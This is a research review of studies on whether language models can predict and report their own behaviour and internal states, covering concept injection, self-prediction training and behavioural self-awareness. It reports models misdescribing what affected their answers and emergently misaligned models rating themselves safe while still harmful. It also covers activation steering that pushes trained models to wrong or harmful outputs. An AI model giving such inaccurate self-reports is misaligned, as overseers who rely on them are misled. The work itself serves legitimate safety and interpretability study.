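Zeng and colleagues trained models on a wider range of questions about themselves. Most of the questions were about edits to a prompt, such as an added instruction or a misleading statement. The table lists the nine question types in their benchmark, with results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training on a mixture of types.

| Question | Skill before | Skill after |
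|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| What exactly will you write? | +0.174 | +0.236 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.110 | −0.015 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.048 | +0.026 |
| How confident are you in your answer? | −0.261 | −0.097 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | −0.058 | +0.112 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.026 | −0.018 |
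| Can you write an edit that changes your answer? | +0.492 | +0.591 |
| How likely is your answer to have a certain feature? | −0.116 | −0.006 |

As before, skill is the model's score minus the dummy predictor's. When the answer is a probability r and the true frequency is g, the score is 1 − (r − g)². For example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of its five solutions did, so it scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.2)², or about 0.48.

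Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models without extra training, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of only 0.147 out of a possible 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and told to give a smaller number than the correct one. It ignored that instruction and answered 1 hour every time. When asked which part of the prompt had affected its answer most, it chose the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction did not change its answers, whereas removing the request for hours changed every answer, usually to 60.

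### What reinforcement learning improved

To create training examples, Zeng and colleagues had another language model propose edits to prompts from about 100 datasets. They gave each prompt, with and without the edit, to the model they were training and recorded whether its answer changed. During reinforcement learning, the model earned up to 1 point for an accurate self-report and half a point for putting it in the required format.

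Average skill across the nine types rose from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.108 to 0.120 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and from 0.080 to 0.127 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this gain came from better formatting. Before training, GPT-OSS often used up its word limit on reasoning before giving an answer. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-reports account for 88% of Qwen's improvement in score, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

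The averages also combine very different results for different types of question. For the two types that ask the model to write text, the dummy predictor scores zero, so nothing is subtracted from the model's score. These two types account for almost all of the positive averages. On the other seven, the mean skill after training was within 0.002 of zero for all three models. Llama started at about −0.10 on these seven, so training took it from worse than the dummy predictor to about equal.

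This comparison is demanding because the dummy predictor uses the model's average behaviour in the test, information the model lacks. A model could identify which edits are more likely to change its answer and still score zero because its estimates were all too high. There were also gains on some types, and after training all three models beat the dummy predictor at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answer.

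### Uneven transfer

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on one type of question at a time. Training Llama to identify the most important part of a prompt raised its score for choosing between edits from −0.058 to 0.148, a larger gain than it got from training on that choice directly. But training Llama to predict whether an edit would change its answer made it slightly worse at estimating its own accuracy, and Qwen became worse at predicting its full output after being trained to do so.

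The results were also mixed for longer conversations, where each model learned to predict how a judge would score its behaviour after a change earlier in the conversation. This improved average skill on the nine types for Llama and GPT-OSS but reduced it for Qwen.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, transferred much worse than reinforcement learning. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama only to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average skill across all nine question types from −0.007 to −0.069, while reinforcement learning on the same type of question raised it to 0.070 in the best run. For Qwen, supervised fine-tuning lowered average skill from 0.108 to −0.019, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.129.

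The supervised models did learn the question they practised. Given one edit that changed its answer and one that did not, Llama gave the first a higher probability about 73% of the time after supervised training, and 70% after reinforcement learning. But the supervised model often produced gibberish when asked other types of question. The lack of transfer is therefore partly due to a lost ability to answer in different formats, which makes the scores weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seem.

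The best supervised training examples contained the model's actual answers with and without the edit, followed by the probability that its answer would change. Examples in which another language model explained the edit's effect worked worse than examples that gave only the probability. This is some evidence that models predict themselves better by working through what they would do than by learning a theory of why they do it.

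### Does it matter whose behaviour it is?

Zeng and colleagues did not find that models consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models can. After training, Qwen could predict the effects of edits on Llama's answers better than Llama could. Qwen was much better at such questions before training, so its general ability may have outweighed any advantage Llama had in predicting itself.

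Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were more evenly matched, and each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own behaviour, compared with 0.085 for Qwen. This resembles the result in *Looking Inward*, but it comes from only one pair of models, and the comparison with Llama went the other way.

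The self-reports were also of little practical use in a test of whether they help people find faults. An AI auditor tried to make the models misbehave, sometimes after reading the models' own accounts of what might cause this. Reading the accounts seemed to help slightly, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

### The moving target

Suppose a model gives in to 60% of users who wrongly correct it, and developers train it to report this figure. The training changes weights that also affect how the model responds to users, and afterwards it gives in to only 50% of them. The model reports 60%, as it was trained to, but that figure describes its behaviour before the training.

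Binder and colleagues noticed that self-prediction training slightly changed their models' behaviour, so they trained the second model on how the first behaved after fine-tuning.

Blandfort and Pawar measured the change directly, using questions about behaviours and opinions in which affirming the behaviour sometimes means answering "yes" and sometimes "no". A model that affirms a behaviour 80% of the time when that means answering "yes", but only 50% when it means answering "no", has a gap of 30 percentage points in favour of "yes". Models have similar overall rates of agreement, but one model's gaps are barely related to another's, so general knowledge of language models helps little in predicting them.

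Blandfort and Pawar trained a model to predict, after seeing several questions of one kind, how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes" to similar questions. The correct answer was its own measured rate. They then tested it on 40 categories of question absent from training, and measured its behaviour again. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual gaps.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in gap |
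|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 4 points |

All four models got better at predicting their gaps, some much better and others somewhat better. Qwen is the clearest example of an outdated self-report, since its predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour changed little, so their predictions matched their old and new behaviour about equally well.

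Llama's results are hard to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar write that it changed the most and partly described its old behaviour, but the published correlations suggest the opposite. They also write that noisy measurements lowered Llama's correlation with its new behaviour, which would make more sense if the correlations for old and new behaviour had been swapped.

Correlations can also hide outdated predictions. If every gap shrank by 20 points and the model kept predicting the old values, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with its new behaviour. The average error in percentage points would reveal the problem.

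A change in behaviour can also make self-knowledge seem to improve. After training, all four models better predicted how their decisions varied with people's age, race or sex. But for three of them, the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor, because training had made these three more typical. For Llama, the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218, while the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.126. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the second increase from the first and attribute the remaining 0.092 to self-knowledge. The corresponding gains for the other models were between 0.065 and 0.289. The models did not consistently improve at predicting their exam results or their tendency to give in to users.

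### Do the labels need refreshing?

One remedy is to keep measuring the model's behaviour during training and update the correct answers to match. Zeng and colleagues tried this and reported no significant difference in supervised training, where their main measure of accuracy was 0.731 without updates and between 0.718 and 0.725 with them. With reinforcement learning, every version with updates did worse, scoring between 0.506 and 0.665, compared with 0.700 without them.

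This is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because the two studies trained models on different behaviours. Learning to report how often it answers "yes" could easily change how often a model does so, whereas learning to predict whether an edit will change the answer to an arithmetic problem has less to do with how the model solves the problem. Zeng and colleagues judged that their models' answers had changed too little for new labels to matter. Both studies used low-rank adapters, so an adapter does not guarantee that a model's behaviour will stay the same.

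Each update also re-measured at most 1,000 examples from a training set of nearly 17,000, so most of the labels stayed old. The test used fresh predictions from the trained model but seems to have compared them with labels from the original model. If so, models scored higher for describing the original behaviour, which would put updated labels at a disadvantage. These results justify using old labels when behaviour barely changes, but they do not show that behaviour barely changes in general.

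### When repeated training settles down

Developers could also train the model on a record of its behaviour, measure its behaviour again, train it on the new record, and repeat. Let x be the rate of some behaviour in the training record, and let F(x) be the rate after training on that record. If the model learns to report the record exactly, its report is true only when F(x) = x, meaning x is a fixed point of F.

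Suppose, with invented numbers, that F(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. If the model starts with a rate of 0.6, training on that record gives a rate of 0.5. Training on 0.5 gives 0.45, then 0.425, and so on towards 0.4. The error in the model's report is 0.1 after one round, 0.05 after two and 0.025 after three. At 0.4, the report is correct and further training changes nothing.

More generally, if F(x) = a + bx and b is not 1, the fixed point is x* = a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b:

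x_t − x* = bᵗ(x₀ − x*)

The process converges from every starting point if b is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, a fixed point may exist without the process ever reaching it:

- If F(x) = 1 − x, a model that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.4, then back to 0.6, and so on forever. A report of 0.5 would have been correct. This could happen if training a model to admit to a behaviour made it avoid that behaviour.
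- If F(x) = 1.1 − 1.2x, the fixed point is again 0.5, but a start of 0.6 leads to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327. Each round overshoots by more than the last.
- If F(x) = 1.5x − 0.2, the fixed point is 0.4, but a start of 0.5 leads to 0.55, then 0.625, and eventually to a model that always shows the behaviour. The reports partly cause the behaviour they describe.

When F is a curve, the process converges from any starting point if, for some fixed number k below 1, any change to the record changes the resulting behaviour by at most k times as much. The same holds for many behaviours at once, as long as k limits their combined change. The case of many behaviours matters because training a model to report one tendency may change another.

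Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction*, their name for prediction that affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They asked when a predictor that is repeatedly retrained on the resulting data will converge.

Their condition is ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the predictor changes, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction of training. The loss must also curve upwards around its minimum, and γ is a lower bound on that curvature. When γ is high, small changes in the data cannot move the best predictor far. If the condition holds, retraining converges to a single stable predictor, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If it doesn't, retraining may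 never converge. In the illustration with squared errors, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

This theorem does not guarantee convergence for language models, because their losses do not have the simple curved shape it assumes. It does imply that experimenters would need to measure how strongly the behaviour after training depends on the record. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, which is not enough to show this. Gemma's small change suggests that its first record was still nearly accurate after training, but if each round moved its behaviour by another 5 points in the same direction, the process would not converge. Training copies of the same model on records with slightly different rates would give a better estimate of how much the record matters.

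A stable and accurate report may not be the one with the lowest loss. In the illustration, suppose training compares the report with the model's behaviour on a single occasion, scored as 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. At the fixed point, the model reports 0.4 and the average squared error is 0.24. If training made it report 0 instead, it would show the behaviour 20% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.20. The error would be lower, even though the report was wrong, because the behaviour would be easier to predict. A training process that accounted for how reports affect behaviour could therefore favour a false report, much as small networks can reduce their self-prediction loss by becoming simpler.

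Developers could keep self-report training from changing the behaviour being reported by confining that training to a separate adapter, switched on only when someone asks the model about itself. But the next update to the model could make the reports out of date, unless the adapter had learned to work them out from the model's current processing instead of memorising how the model used to behave.

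## Can a model be trained to report its internal states?

A model can learn to predict its own answers without access to the process that produces them. Concept injection tests for that access by changing a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Researchers first used it to test ordinary models, and have since used it to train models to report their internal states.

### How concept injection works

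Lindsey's procedure for a concept such as "bread" has four steps.

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its hidden state at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average hidden state for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents the concept.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
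3. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, add the pattern to its hidden state h at the same layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
4. Have another language model judge the reply. It counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the right one.

The order matters in the last step because an injection also steers what a model writes, so the model could otherwise infer the concept from its own words.

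Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through its layers. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Several controls make simple explanations less likely. The same injections did not make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Claude might have claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. But when he asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, two of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of an injection.

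Another experiment tested whether Claude uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to claim that it had meant to say it, and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have this effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on its activations before the reply, as well as on the text.

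### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept into a small model may simply make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a particular sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. After they adjusted for the model's usual tendency to answer "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% in the best condition.

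They then used the same injections with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the best condition, injections raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was factual. The two shifts were almost identical in every other condition as well, so the apparent detection was entirely due to a bias toward "yes". The model usually preferred "no" by 3.96 on the same scale, so even the largest average shift was too small to change its answer.

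A bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model choose between sentences, however. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified the more strongly altered of two sentences up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the concepts were injected in the first few layers.

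Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection. A simpler explanation is that a large disturbance makes a sentence stand out, and the model picks whichever sentence stands out most. Repeating the same injections but asking which sentence was most important would help test this explanation.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Larger open models do better on the original test, but they rarely identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of intelligible replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the trials without injections. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

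Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what. When the models name the right concept, it is because the injection steers them towards writing about it.

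Two further experiments support this. When Qwen's previous message was the injected word itself, such as "Bread", its rate of correct identification rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it named the concept much less often.

Their controls also show that the detection result is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even in a condition where it rarely reported injections in another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias toward making such claims does not fully explain the result.

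### Asking after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a prewritten conversation. They removed this injection before asking the model about it, so the model could succeed only by using information stored while it processed the earlier text.

By default, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. The injection raised the model's probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results raised that probability to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

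The model's hidden states also contained more information about the injection than its answers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, but the final layers reduced it sharply.

The wording of the prompt had large effects that are difficult to reconcile with accurate self-knowledge:

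- With the same document, the model was right 70% of the time when the researchers correctly described the injection, and 84% of the time when they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights.
- Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" also gave 84% accuracy when the added document was meaningless filler. But a model could answer that question just by reacting to the concept.
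- For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The injections hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that they could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the best prompt, identification from a late layer was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Under that prompt, the model could not detect whether a concept had been injected, so the result need not contradict the claim that detection carries no information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such results show only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

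### An injection, or anything unusual?

In the original test, anything odd happens only in trials with an injection, so a model could pass by reporting any abnormality. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they did not alter the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections in trials with real injections and rarely in ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When the researchers then offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama mostly chose "injection" whatever had happened, and Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

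This is strong evidence that the models were not specifically detecting injections, since the true explanation was written in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against all self-monitoring, because a model might notice an internal state without knowing its cause, just as a person can know that a tune is running through their head without knowing what put it there. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect models could learn to distinguish the two cases with training.

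### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar and colleagues, describes how Gemma 3 27B detects changes injected into its activations. Groups of internal features called gates make the model answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to changes in the activations in a particular direction. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "yes". Resetting the most important gates to their usual activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

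Different layers handle identification, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results. The circuit is also more complicated than a simple bias towards "yes". In 23.3% of the tested pairs of readily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts' patterns and the exact opposite of that difference. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of these could have pushed the model towards "yes".

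Models gain the ability to detect injections only in the training that follows their initial training on text. Before any further training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning on example replies did not help, but preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, did. After preference training, the detection rate was 14.4 points higher than the false-positive rate, compared with 0.6 points when the pairs of replies were shuffled. The pairs did not need to cover any particular subject. Nobody has explained why learning to prefer better replies has this effect.

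Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like introspection. Only the companies that built the most promising models can run this kind of test on them, and Shiller argues that those companies now have to show that their models are different. That seems right for Claude, whose 20% success rate was measured with good controls but without Singh and colleagues' manipulated prompts.

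### Training models to detect injections

A model needs very little training to get better at detecting injected concepts. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers that Gemma adds to its activations at one layer, whatever the input. On 100 concepts absent from training, this raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with correct identification by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The added numbers are the same with or without an injection, so they carry no information about whether one occurred. The rest of the network must already have had that information, so the training mostly made the model more likely to report it. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests had a similar effect, raising detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives rose from zero to 7.3%.

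In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models more extensively, using low-rank adapters and 500 concepts. In half of the training examples, the model had to report an injection and name the concept. The other half included prompts that suggested the wrong concept, injections of random noise, and trials with no injection. The table gives results for four of the models on 121 new concepts.

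| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct concept after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there wasn't one. In Gemma 2 9B, the patterns for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the later layers, and this direction led the model to report an injection.

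To find out what the detector responded to, Rivera and Africa computed patterns for the same concepts by other methods. They compared these with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the patterns from methods that produced similarities above 0.6, but only 1% to 9% from methods that produced similarities below 0.3. It had therefore learned to recognise a family of patterns rather than disturbances in general. Some of this selectivity came from training, since the examples included random noise that the model had to ignore.

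### Detection without resistance

Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect interference with their activations are also better at resisting it. They injected patterns that pushed models towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. Every trained model they tested gave the wrong answer more often than its untrained version. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

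Part of this increase is misleading. Strong injections often made the untrained models produce gibberish, which did not count as the chosen wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. But training did damage the models. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% after, even without an injection. Gemma's score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

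The training rewarded models for reporting injections but never for acting on them, much as Xie's first agents had no connection between self-monitoring and decisions. By the working standard, these models' self-reports are accurate and depend on the states they describe, but the models cannot use that information beyond the task they were trained on.

### Did the training produce a self-model?

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether a model that had learned to detect injections could also control its internal states and reason about them. They asked this because, according to attention schema theory, which Graziano had helped to develop, a self-model should help a system control its own processing.

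They trained two adapters for Gemma 3 27B. One learned only to report whether there was an injection, while the other also learned to name the concept. Their design removed several possible shortcuts:

- They injected patterns only while the model read the prompt, at a lower strength than Lindsey's, so the injection did not directly steer the words of the reply.
- They asked about detection and identification in separate prompts, so that a model could not claim to detect an injection as an excuse to talk about the concept.
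- They varied the required answers. Some prompts asked for "east" if there was an injection and "west" if there was not, which a general bias towards "yes" would not help with.
- They recalculated the concept patterns every 50 training steps, because training could change how the model represented each concept.

On 50 new concepts, both adapters detected every injection and gave no false positives. The second adapter also named the right concept 84.6% of the time. Without training, the model reported an injection in 37.2% of trials that had one and 75.4% of those that didn't.

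However, training the model to detect injections did not teach it to identify the injected concept. With an adapter trained only on detection, the model named the right concept 2.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the untrained model.

The researchers then tested control, using a task adapted from Lindsey. The model had to copy a sentence about an old photograph while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated concept, such as "fuel". They measured how much more strongly its activations represented the concept when it was told to think about it than when it was told not to. Neither adapter changed this difference significantly. Training on detection seemed to improve control slightly (p = 0.12), and training on identification seemed to make it slightly worse (p = 0.06).

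Finally, they asked the models whether an injected concept was a living thing, where one might find it, or what its opposite was, without letting them name the concept. On the first question, both the detection-trained model and the untrained model answered "living" for all six concepts, including "concrete" and "spears". Overall, the trained models did not seem to do better than the untrained one.

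Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that their model learned anything like the self-models in theories of consciousness. A detector for unusual activations, plus a separate mapping from injected patterns to their names, would explain the model's success on the trained tasks and its failure on the others. They add that Rivera and Africa's models became easier to steer, whereas one would expect them to become harder to steer if detection helped with self-control.

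This is a reasonable interpretation, but each test of reasoning about concepts used only six concepts. Some failures also suggest a fixed habit of naming the concept more than a lack of information about it. The model trained on identification kept naming concepts even when told not to. It answered "Popes" when asked whether popes were living or nonliving, and placed tulips at "the tulip festival!" Training on several kinds of question about each injected concept would show whether more varied tasks lead to more flexible knowledge.

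### Reporting states that occur naturally

A model never encounters injected concepts in ordinary use, so its confidence in an answer is a more natural state to report. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right.

On questions close to the training data, the trained models' reported confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked the consistency of their answers, meaning how strongly they favoured one option over the rest. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later, and only the ability to track consistency transferred to new sets of questions.

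Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, which is consistent but wrong. The model can use its own probabilities for the options to report its consistency, but it cannot tell from them that Canberra is the right answer. To predict the mistake, it would have to learn separately that it is unreliable about capitals, which would not help it predict mistakes in chemistry. This may be why only one of the two kinds of report transferred. Such training may therefore not help models recognise the mistakes they make confidently.

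### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question about how they produce their outputs: what an internal feature represents, how changing certain activations would affect the output, and which parts of a prompt influenced the output. They used existing tools for analysing networks to work out the correct answers. The models learned to answer these questions for new cases.

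MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues for training a model to explain itself instead of training a separate one to study it. Learning to behave in line with short explanations could make a model more predictable, and users could tell the same model that explains its behaviour how to change it. The post presents this as an early research programme that still needs testing.

Li and colleagues' models generally explained themselves better than other models could, but this advantage could come from shared representations alone. Suppose a researcher takes a pattern of activations from one model and asks both that model and a second one what it means. The first model has learned to turn such patterns into words. The second represents the same concepts with different patterns, so it must first learn to translate them. The first will probably do better, but so would an exact copy of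 it, even though the pattern didn't come from the copy. If shared representations were responsible, models more similar to the one being explained should give better explanations, and Li and colleagues found that they did.

Concept injection is a better test in this respect, because a copy that reads the same text without the injection has no evidence that it happened. To show that a self-explanation depends on more than shared representations, researchers would need a similar difference between the model and its copy, such as a change to one model's computation that the prompt does not reveal.

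### Changing the state by training the report

Most of this research leaves the model's internal state as it is and trains the model to report it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes counterfactual reflection training, which instead trains what a model would say in order to change how it thinks.

Researchers have used a method to find the internal representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the likelihood of each word the model might write, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They could then list the words that a given state made more likely. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

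Only a small part of a model's activity takes this form. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts people can describe and control, as opposed to the unconscious processing that adjusts their posture. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The researchers inferred that training a model on what it *would* say in a situation might change how it reasons there, even when nobody asks. They trained the model on examples in which it is interrupted, asked to reflect, and responds with a set of ethical principles. When they tested it in the original situations without interrupting it, its behaviour improved, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared among its internal representations in those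 situations, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

This training improved behaviour but was not designed to make self-reports more accurate. The researchers chose the principles instead of measuring what the model already thought, and a representation of "honest" may be about the situation rather than the model. However, the experiment shows that training a model's statements can change the processing those statements might later be used to describe. A model's reports could therefore become accurate because its internal states changed to match what it was taught to say, without the model learning anything about its earlier states.

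## Can accurate self-reports appear without being taught?

A model trained on self-reports can learn what to say without learning about itself. A cleaner test is to train a model only to behave in a certain way and then ask it to describe that behaviour. If it can do so accurately, training on an ordinary task has produced self-knowledge as a by-product.

### Describing a learned tendency

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. In one experiment, the examples were choices between options such as a small guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a large one. The model learned to pick the riskier option, though nothing in the examples labelled it as risky. Lindsey quotes a sample result in which a model was asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking",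 even though the prompt contained no examples of its choices.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without using the word itself.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open models. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The small adapter had rank one and changed a single layer, while the large one changed every layer.

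| Trained behaviour | Small adapter | Large adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting a person to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting a person to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Self-descriptions can also change when later training reverses a behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Such training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. To reverse this effect, they then trained the same models on the correct answers. They put a second set of models through the same two stages, using insecure code and then secure code.

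Self-rated and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models, but the two did not always change together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the wrong answers to 0.43 after the correct ones, while their average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model became nearly harmless again, but the two smaller ones rated themselves as safe while still giving harmful replies. The scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten replies to each provocative prompt. Even so, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the second round of training had worked.

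A model that has learned to act like a villain may call itself evil because a villain in a story would say so. Its self-rating would then be another example of the learned behaviour, which the model could produce without examining itself.

### One direction for acting and describing

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning changes a model that learns to make risky or safe choices. The researchers trained an adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added to the model's activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line for both texts, so the adapter was doing something close to adding one fixed pattern, known as a steering vector.

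They then removed the adapter and added a fixed pattern directly, which was enough to produce both the choices and the self-descriptions. When they converted the pattern for safe choices into words, the words included "cautious" and "lowering". Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single pattern also worked for insecure code and Make Me Say.

A simple explanation is that the model already has a representation of risk, which it uses both to choose between lotteries and to write about risk. Fine-tuning would strengthen that representation, making the model more likely to pick the risky option and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. It could give that answer without observing its choices or reasoning about them.

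Each pattern is specific to one behaviour. The patterns for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the pattern for risk, the model described its code as insecure only about 20% of the time. When they added the one for insecure code, it described itself as risk-seeking about 11% of the time. So fine-tuning does not seem to switch on a general ability for self-description in these models.

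Lindsey interprets the same result differently. He argues that models need privileged access to their internals to describe a learned tendency, and that the success of a steering vector points to an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. The pattern is inside the model and the prompt does not reveal it, but a pattern that makes a model more likely to write "risk" would produce the same answer whether or not the model represents the tendency as its own. Asking the model about someone else's attitude to risk would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it called everyone risk-seeking, its answer about itself would be weak evidence that it represents the tendency as its own.

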